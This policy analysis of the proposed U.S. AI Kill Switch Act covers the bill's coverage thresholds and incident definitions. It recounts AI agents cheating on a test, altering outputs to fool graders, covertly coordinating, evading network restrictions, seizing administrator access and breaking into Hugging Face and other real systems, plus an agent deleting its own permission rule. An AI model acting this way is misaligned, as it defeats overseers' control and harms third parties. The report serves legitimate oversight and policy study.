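# Incident reporting and graduated response in the AI Kill Switch Act

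## What the AI Kill Switch Act is and where it stands

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. It would also let DHS order a company to restrict or stop a system after such an incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee at the end of November.

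The bill calls a company subject to its duties a "covered entity" and the AI system in question a "covered technology". Both definitions depend on how much the computing behind the system cost and how much the company earns from it. The duties are triggered by a "covered incident", which can be anything from a system hiding its actions from a monitor to an accident that kills ten people. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency-order provisions.

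### Legal form

The draft bill is fifteen pages long, and nearly all of it is one new section, 2220F, of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the statute that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The section would be added to the provisions on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks and essential services such as power and water. The bill would give nearly all its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security "acting through the Director" of CISA, so in practice CISA would run the scheme.

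The AI Kill Switch Act would direct DHS to issue rules requiring companies to file reports and maintain a shutdown mechanism, rather than impose those requirements itself. DHS would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In rulemaking, a federal agency turns a general command in a statute into detailed requirements, usually by publishing a draft, taking public comments and then issuing a final version. A final rule binds companies much as a statute does, and they can challenge it in court.

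Ninety days is very little time to write the rules, since major rules commonly take a year or more, and the bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline. No company has to file a report until the rules exist. The emergency power rests on the statute alone, so on a plain reading DHS could issue an order from the day of enactment, possibly before any rule requires the company receiving it to be able to comply.

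DHS would also revise the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule, on the same 90-day and yearly schedule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described CISA as also deciding which incidents count, but the bill does not expressly instruct the agency to revise the definition of an incident. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu told a Washington conference on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards and leave agencies to carry them out, because specific requirements written into law could need revisiting as the technology changes. The bill does not list what an incident report must contain, for example, and much of what companies would have to do remains unknown until DHS specifies it.

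CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI system, so the standards could appear three months after the binding rule that requires companies to be able to shut one down.

The text on Lieu's website is a draft stamped 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced. The official U.S. Congress record lists the introduced bill as H.R. 9917, with the same title and statement of purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced bill as having the same cost and revenue thresholds, 90-day and 15-day deadlines, and penalties as the draft, and quotes the same exclusion for incidents during structured testing. The two versions therefore agree on the main figures, though smaller wording changes elsewhere are possible.

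### The press release and the text

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced the bill in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which sums it up in three bullet points. These are a fair guide to what the sponsors want but a less reliable one to what the text requires, and the largest gap concerns the graduated response. Under the text, DHS must require incident reports but only has to "consider" the graduated framework when it writes the rules.

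The first bullet point is that companies must maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system. The bill's text lists four abilities that the rules must require:

- stopping inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs
- terminating user access
- suspending access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shutting the system down

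That list does not include throttling, which means slowing a system by limiting its speed, users or computing power. Throttling appears a page later, among the measures DHS must consider.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "shall consider" requiring a capability based on a graduated response framework when drafting the rules, with measures ranging from throttling to full shutdown. An agency told to consider a requirement has to take the matter up and should have a defensible reason if it declines, but it does not have to adopt anything. The second bullet point and the section's heading both suggest a stronger provision. According to the bullet point, the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework", ranging from a slowdown for lesser incidents to a complete shutdown for the gravest. The heading names a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" alongside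 the shutdown standard. The text also does not require a company to write a plan for how it would respond to an incident.

The release has some basis for the claim. A separate, binding provision requires any emergency order to call for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But that provision governs what DHS may order after an incident has occurred. The framework would apply earlier, when there is evidence of a credible risk of one, and would set out in advance which intermediate steps a company must be able to take. If DHS left the framework out of the rules, it could still order a slowdown, but the company might not have built the means to carry one out.

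The third bullet point pairs incident reporting with the preservation of forensic records, "so we actually learn from failures". It is accurate about reporting, but the duty to preserve records arises only when DHS issues an emergency order. The company must then keep the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and the telemetry (the logs and measurements a running system produces). The statute would not require a company that reported an incident but received no order to keep either, unless DHS added that duty by rule.

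Others have also described the government's power loosely. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the release that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described authority over models "that the government deems too dangerous". The bill's text is narrower than both descriptions. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so believing that a model is dangerous would not be enough.

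### Origins and reasons

The sponsors tie the bill to two events. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them for everyone. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code.

The release says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI disclosed its breach two days before the bill's introduction. That is eight days later than the draft on Lieu's site, so the breach can explain the urgency around the bill but probably did little to shape its wording. The Commerce episode came early enough to do so, and Lieu bases the case for new legal authority on that episode. In an op-ed of 14 August, Lieu argued that Washington had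 "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that nobody had designed for AI emergencies, with no defined thresholds and no middle course between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and that the procedure should exist before an emergency comes.

This is a persuasive argument for giving DHS a defined power with a stated trigger and a route of appeal. It is a weaker argument for the bill as drafted, because Lieu complains that graduated options are missing, and the bill leaves those options to the department's discretion.

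Lieu's other reason, given in the press release, is that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions or controlling transport. He warns that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". Moran is more cautious in tone. He says that AI will and should keep advancing, and that stewardship means humans keep the ability to control what they build. Both sponsors present the bill as compatible with fast development. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu compared the bill to crash testing for cars and said "We don't slow down how they build their models". The bill's text supports this, since it places no limit on training and requires no approval before release.

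### Supporters

The release lists four advocacy groups that work on AI policy and safety as backing the bill: ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation. A fifth entry, "AI and National Security Lead", is evidently the job title of Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whom the release also quotes in support. The list includes no AI companies.

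The bill's endorsers give different reasons for supporting it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues on commercial grounds that developers who can monitor and stop their systems will ship faster and win customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says nothing in current law guarantees that a company can shut down its own model. Connor Leahy of ControlAI sees the bill as a first step, with more work remaining on "the risk of human extinction posed by superintelligent AI". In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie endorses the bill on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation in milder terms, as a commonsense safeguard.

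The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute. According to the release, 86% of voters "support requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", with majorities among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. The release does not give the question, the sample size or the dates. It is also easy to express support for an off switch in a survey, and the reported figure covers only the shutdown capability, not incident reports or whether DHS should have the power to order a shutdown.

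### Status in Congress

The bill is with the House Committee on Homeland Security. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported no subcommittee action, hearing or vote. Moran is the only cosponsor Roll Call named when the bill was introduced. Press coverage has not identified a Senate companion, or matching bill. Without one, the Senate would have to take up the House text after the House passed it.

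On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. A single objection is enough to stop a bill under that procedure. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to use the switch with the companies, so it lacks the government order that is central to the House bill.

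That complaint applies less to Lieu and Moran's bill, because its thresholds limit it to very expensive systems and very large revenues. Paul's second objection would apply fully. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes him calling it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor without first hearing from the people in it.

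The prospects for AI legislation in general also looked poor in the autumn. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported an Associated Press canvass of Congress in which members of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Sources quoted in Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, saw one exception before 2027, a separate measure that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing.

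Lieu has nonetheless pressed for passage in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the next Congress on 3 January 2027. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November. Passage before the new Congress convenes looks unlikely, because the bill had not left its first committee by the end of November and would still need to pass the House and the Senate and go to the president for signature. Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so if H.R. 9917 has not passed by 3 January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number.

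A second attempt would be in a stronger position in the House because Democrats will control the chamber and, on 18 November, elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post there. Saxena reports that Lieu expects the change of control to bring more AI hearings and more votes. Lieu plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of December, which would let states go beyond the federal standards but not below them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, would have barred states from adding certain obligations of their own.

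## Which companies and AI systems it covers

The duties in the draft bill before the U.S. Congress apply only when an AI system and the company behind it both meet the bill's definitions. A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. A covered entity is a company that operates such a system and offers it to others, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

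### The $100 million computing test

Under the test, a company would have to value its computing at the cloud rate regardless of what it actually spent, even if it uses only its own chips.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, the chip most often used in price comparisons. At that price, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8×10^11 chip-seconds, enough for about 7×10^25 operations.

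Most current H100 rental prices are above $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October: $2.74 in transactions with specialist AI cloud companies, and a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $5.97 for chips reserved in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has an index of earlier prices and explains its method in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The table shows what $100 million buys at each price. The last row is for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, and assumes 9×10^14 useful operations a second.

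| Chip and price measure | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, index, second half of 2023 | $6.62 | 15 million | 2.2×10^25 |
| H100, index, March 2026 | $2.80 | 36 million | 5.1×10^25 |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 36 million | 5.3×10^25 |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | 28 million | 4.1×10^25 |
| H100, AWS reserved, October 2026 | $5.97 | 17 million | 2.4×10^25 |
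| B200, index, April 2026 | $3.68 | 27 million | 8.8×10^25 |

The three October prices differ by a factor of more than two, so there is no single "prevailing" price for DHS to look up, and the bill leaves the choice to the Secretary. A model that took 4.5×10^25 operations would cost $86 million at the transaction price and $110 million at the advertised median. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that posted prices are a poor guide because most rentals are under contracts of six months or longer at privately negotiated rates. Contract prices also tend to be lower, so using them would put more models below the cost threshold.

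A fixed dollar threshold exempts increasingly large models as computing gets cheaper. A model that took 3×10^25 operations would have cost about $138 million at the late-2023 index price and $58 million in March 2026. The bill does not specify which date's price to use. The wording ("would exceed") suggests the price when DHS applies the test, in which case a model could drop out of coverage while people were still using it. California's law avoids this problem by setting its threshold at 10^26 operations, which would cost about $190 million at October's transaction price.

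But chip rental prices do not fall every year. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that renting chips had become more expensive over the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a more recent glut. The line could move in either direction over a few months, but it will probably rise over several years, mainly because newer chips do more computation per dollar, as the B200 row shows.

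The largest models should stay well above the $100 million threshold. SemiAnalysis describes AI developers signing long contracts for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Even at the B200 price, a cluster of 24,000 would use $100 million of computing in about seven weeks. Cheaper computing matters more for slightly less advanced models, which may eventually reach the abilities that worry the sponsors today at a cost below the threshold.

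The bill also doesn't specify which computing counts. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the test applies to a model "trained" with that much computing, but the bill says "developed". Development could include failed training runs, small experiments and later fine-tuning, which would all raise a model's total. It is also unclear whether a company that adapts someone else's model has to add the computing used to make the original. DHS would need to answer both questions before a company near the threshold could know whether it is covered.

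### Three conditions for a company

A company has to meet all three conditions to be a covered entity:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to a third party through a programmatic interface (a connection that lets other software use the model), a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

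None of these conditions requires the company to have built the system. The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill binds "developers". The developer and the operator are usually the same company, but where they differ, the duties fall on the operator.

The Act could cover some software companies that have never trained a large model. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant built on another firm's model operates a system that incorporates the model, offers the assistant as a hosted service and could well earn $500 million from it. But the company could shut off only its own product, not the model itself. DHS could address this in the rules by matching each company's duties to what it controls.

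Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding coverage by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. Deciding which revenue comes "from" the technology is harder. Revenue from chatbot subscriptions plainly counts, but the bill gives no method for dividing up the price of an office software package with AI features, or the advertising income from a search engine that displays AI answers.

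### Internal and new models

A company that used a powerful model only for its own work would not be a covered entity, even if the model were more capable than anything on sale, because it would not be offering the model to a third party. The bill sets no minimum number of outside users, so offering a preview to a handful of customers would seem to make the company a covered entity.

On a plain reading of the Act, however, a company that already qualifies because of a commercial product, such as a public chatbot, must also be able to shut down its unreleased models if they cost enough to develop. The shutdown duty extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and nothing in that phrase limits it to technology the company sells. A narrower reading is possible, and DHS could remove the doubt in the rules. The question matters in practice because one of the two models in OpenAI's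 July breach was unreleased, as Tom's Hardware notes.

The revenue condition is based on the previous year's revenue, which can delay coverage of new models. A company that releases its first product in January has no qualifying revenue until the following January, and it could earn billions in the meantime without having to report to DHS.

For a company with older products, coverage may depend on whether "such technology" means one model or a whole product line. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean revenue from "a model", while Politico keeps the bill's vague phrase. Under the one-model reading, every new model starts with no revenue. Companies replace their models quickly, so some models may never have a full calendar year of sales. SemiAnalysis credited Anthropic's growth in early 2026 to Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude Code, but by June the company had released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos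 5.

Even on the one-model reading, a single model that earned $500 million last year is enough to make the company a covered entity, and the duties then probably extend to its other models. Of the companies that would otherwise be covered, this reading would exclude only those with no single model that earned $500 million, such as a company that earned $2 billion from five models at $400 million each.

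The product-line reading seems better. In federal statutes, a singular word includes the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. The bill also defines an AI system to include software that operates autonomously by using AI, so a coding agent could count as one continuing "technology" even when the company changes the model inside it. But the computing test makes most sense when applied to one model at a time. Adding a sentence to the definition would resolve the ambiguity.

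### Open weights, resellers and foreign developers

A developer that only publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run would probably not be a covered entity. It would not be operating the model for anyone, and a download is not much like a hosted service. Rep. Ted Lieu said in a CNBC interview reproduced by his office that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though they might later become "part of the alert system". He called them "a difficult problem" because people who download a model can change it however they like and the developer can no longer fix it.

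A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the bill, but the bill does not exempt open-weight models as such. A cloud company that hosts one for paying customers both operates it and makes it available, so the company would qualify if the model cost enough and its revenue from the model reached $500 million. A developer that published the weights and also sold enough hosted access would qualify too. Copies that other people run on their own machines would mostly fall outside the scheme, and nobody could reliably recall them.

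The same reasoning applies to a cloud company that resells access to another firm's closed model. If the model runs on the cloud company's servers and customers reach it through the company's interface, the cloud company probably meets the first two conditions. The developer may also qualify through its direct sales, in which case both would have to report the same incident. "Gross revenue" might mean everything customers pay or only the part the cloud company keeps, which could determine whether the company reaches $500 million.

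SemiAnalysis reports that the biggest deals between cloud companies and AI developers are often "bare metal", meaning that the customer rents the machines and runs its own software on them. In these deals, the cloud company does not operate the model in any ordinary sense, although it could cut the power.

The definitions do not mention nationality. A foreign developer that sold hosted access in the United States could meet all three conditions, and the $500 million is not limited to American sales. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the case for applying the bill to a company with no American customers would be weak. DHS could investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", but that does not give it a way to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. The bill would mostly not cover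 Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI, because Americans can run their models without buying anything from them.

### Personal, academic and non-commercial use

The bill exempts an entity that operates a covered technology, or makes one available, for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". The exemption has little effect under the present thresholds, because a university laboratory or a hobbyist will not have $500 million in revenue from an AI system. It depends on how people use the technology rather than on the operator's legal form, so a nonprofit that sold access to businesses could not rely on it.

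The exemption would matter more if DHS changed the definitions. The department's duty to update them is subject to the exemption, so even if it lowered the revenue threshold to zero, the Act would still not cover a purely academic project.

### The power to redefine both terms

Apart from that exemption, the bill sets no upper or lower limit on the yearly updates. DHS must consider:

- whether the cost of compliance would unduly burden small businesses
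- the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities
- what the technology can do, how companies deploy it and how they make its weights available
- anything else the Secretary finds relevant

The drafters may have expected that DHS might lower the revenue threshold, or drop it for some companies, which would explain why a bill that applies only above $500 million in revenue mentions small businesses. The national-security factor also suggests this, since a company can build a dangerous hacking model before it has many customers. The reference to weights gives DHS a basis for covering open-weight developers, which would be the obvious route to the alert system Lieu mentioned.

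DHS could use the same power to fix several of the problems above. It could replace the dollar figure with a number of operations, define "such technology" as a product line, or cover models that a company uses only internally. It could also raise the thresholds until almost no company qualified. Either way, it would need to give reasons that could survive a court challenge. A company might argue that a power to "update" a definition does not include replacing it, so small adjustments would be legally safer than a complete rewrite.

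### Companies that probably qualify today

Anthropic almost certainly qualifies. SemiAnalysis put its annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion a few months later. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the first figure implies sales of about $750 million in December 2025. That month alone would meet the $500 million annual threshold if sales from all its models count together. At $25 billion a year, a model that brought in a quarter of Anthropic's sales would pass $500 million in about a month, so from 2027 counting only one model's sales would probably make little difference to the company.

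OpenAI very probably qualifies too, because it sells hosted access to models of the same class and is Anthropic's main rival for market share. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to large models through their cloud businesses and are likely to qualify, although their AI revenue is mixed with other sales. Meta is harder to place because it earns most of its money from advertising, so its status could depend on whether DHS treats some of that income as coming from its AI systems.

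Smaller developers may move in and out of coverage as prices change. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Phillips reports that token prices plunged in 2026 because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, while growth in spending slowed sharply. A developer with revenue near $500 million could therefore cut its prices and drop below the threshold even as more people came to rely on its system.

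## Which incidents count

The definition of a "covered incident" determines what companies must report and when DHS can issue an emergency order. If the definition leaves out a type of incident, DHS may never hear about it and cannot issue an emergency order in response.

The draft before the U.S. Congress lists four kinds of event:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system
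- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Unintended conduct must also cause a minimum level of harm, but the other three can count without causing any.

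### How far the categories reach

Interference with a shutdown is the only category that does not depend on what the AI system does. The wording would cover an employee who blocked an instruction to switch a model off, as well as a model that evaded the instruction. The instruction must be lawful but need not come from the government, so one from the company's own engineers should be enough. An instruction to slow a system down is not a shutdown instruction, so a model that resisted throttling would have to count under another category.

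The harm category does not define "economic damages." If a faulty agent cost each of 20,000 businesses $5,000, the total would be $100 million, but the bill does not specify whether a company should add such losses together.

Concealment has to be from a "mechanism", so a model that misled a customer would probably not qualify, while one that hid the same action from an automated monitor would. Whether a failed attempt counts is less clear, because if the monitor detects the action anyway, the model has arguably not concealed it.

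Loss of control is the broadest category. The bill gives four examples:

- behaving contrary to the developer's or operator's instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure or other high stakes
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorized access to the system's own model weights

The definition introduces its examples with the word "including", so other cases can qualify. Press accounts have tended to describe the category too narrowly. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described it as a model carrying out a "risky action" that its developer did not intend, but the definition does not mention risk. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* described an unauthorized goal "in a high-stakes setting", a condition the bill attaches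 only to the first example.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a covered model, with a rule that the agent must ask before installing software. When a task stalls, the agent edits a settings file to remove the rule, installs what it needs and finishes the job. Nobody loses anything, but the agent has altered an operational rule without authorization, which matches one of the bill's examples almost word for word.

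In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI describes an agent in training that was asked to give a post on a practice social media site a particular timestamp. The site had no function for that, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) cites a more damaging case from April, when an agent deleted a software company's whole production database while trying to fix a login problem.

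Each of the bill's examples of lost control is probably enough by itself, since the drafters presumably listed them to settle what counts. But the examples follow the phrase "including with respect to", which could mean that they count only when the system is also pursuing an unintended goal. Under that reading, neither the hypothetical agent nor these two would qualify, because all three were pursuing the goal they had been given and only the method was unauthorized. This would spare companies from reporting trivial rule changes, but it would also exclude many serious incidents, because agents that break into other companies' systems have usually been trying to finish an assigned task too.

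If so, DHS could receive a great many reports. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. The bill does not expressly let DHS add a minimum level of harm to the definition, but the department could ask for only a short notice in minor cases. An emergency order would still have to be proportionate, so a changed settings file could not justify shutting down a model.

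### The exclusion for testing

Developers test models by trying to make them misbehave, and a good test may produce concealment or resistance to shutdown many times a day. A duty to report every instance would send DHS more results than it could handle and give companies a reason to test less, so some exclusion for test results is sensible.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. It does not define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether that testing must also take place in a controlled environment.

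There are reasonable arguments for and against requiring "other structured testing" to be contained like red-teaming. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, which would suggest that the other testing should resemble red-teaming. But the bill treats red-teaming as structured testing that meets three extra requirements. If all structured testing had to meet them, the words "or other structured testing" would add nothing.

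The phrase could also cover activities that few people would call a laboratory test. A company might give a new model to a thousand customers for a month, record the results and describe this as structured testing. If DHS accepted that description, an incident affecting those customers would not be reportable.

Misbehavior in a training run seems to count, because the exclusion mentions only testing. Much of modern training consists of giving a model tasks and rewarding good results, which looks similar to testing, but its purpose is to change the model rather than to assess it.

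The exclusion also applies to some of the evidence that the bill's supporters rely on. In the sponsors' press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to models that tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Chaudhry says this happened "in controlled testing", so none of it would be a covered incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face. It gave a fuller account five weeks later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report.

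The events began during training in May, when OpenAI was running its models as agents, which work through a task on their own using software tools. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unintended message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet, although OpenAI had blocked direct access. An internal team saw some of this around the time it happened, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant the message board was.

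In late June, agents gained administrator control of the package service while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage of the service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

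A day later the agents had internet access again and a new message board. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a few accounts and an application belonging to customers of other services.

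Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert there on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

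A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part while running with reduced safeguards. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July and reported no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the breach. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, although OpenAI's version did not.

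Some agents recorded doubts in their written reasoning, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. Others declined to take part. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said current models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

### Whether the breach would count

Leaving the testing exclusion aside, the breach would almost certainly count as a loss-of-control scenario. The agents got around network restrictions, changed the configuration of systems they had no permission to administer and broke into another company. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Some agents qualify even on the strict reading, which requires an unintended goal, because they stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group.

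The other three categories fit less well. OpenAI does not describe any agent resisting a shutdown instruction, and it reports neither deaths nor a figure for economic damage. Concealment is harder to rule out, because some models tried to erase or alter their outputs so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating. But a grader is not obviously a monitoring mechanism, and OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts to alter the record of a model's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

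The classification therefore depends on the exclusion. The breach arguably falls within it because it happened during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were still working on test tasks while they were inside Hugging Face's servers. ExploitGym is structured in the ordinary sense, and the phrase "other structured testing" does not expressly require a test to stay contained. A company facing fines could also argue that it had no fair notice of such a requirement.

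According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach might also be excluded because it involved an unreleased model and the bill covers systems offered to third parties. This argument is weaker, because the bill may well apply to a covered company's unreleased models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

The argument for including the breach is that it went beyond the test. Red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of this one by 8 July. Hugging Face's production servers were never part of the test, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, so the attack on them was literally "outside of" the testing. The exclusion is also meant to let developers provoke bad behavior safely, and there is no reason for it to protect behavior that escapes and harms someone else.

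Inclusion fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording somewhat favors exclusion. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, then excludes other structured testing without repeating that condition. A company's lawyers would at least have a respectable case for not reporting, which is a serious weakness in a duty meant to tell the government about this kind of event.

The events in May might be easier to classify than the breach. They happened in training runs, so the exclusion would probably not apply, and agents had already got around OpenAI's restrictions to reach the internet. If the internal team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI has said, with hindsight, that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. These early signs are the strongest argument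 for a broad loss-of-control category with no minimum harm, because the agents had done little damage at that stage.

Most commentators think the breach falls outside the bill, with varying confidence. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that it would fall "entirely" outside. Fox News asked whether the breach would trigger the kill switch and answered "Probably not", and Tom's Hardware thought an identical event "wouldn't appear to trigger" the emergency power. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said only that the breach "may not itself qualify". None of them considers the earlier events in training.

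The sponsors sometimes talk as though the bill covers the breach. Their release presents the bill as addressing problems raised by two incidents, including the breach, and Lieu's op-ed opens with it. Rozen quotes a post in which Lieu called the bill a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". At other times the sponsors describe the bill's coverage more narrowly. The release refers to future incidents involving a "deployed" model, and in the CNBC interview Lieu spoke of finding a flaw "after you complete your model". None of these statements mentions the testing exclusion.

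Timing may explain the mismatch. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft predates both companies' disclosures. But the sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill.

Congress could easily fix the problem by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act offers another approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that bill excludes a model's deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and its loss-of-control trigger appears to cover any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

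### Other incidents during testing

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The outcomes differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
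- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it recognized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

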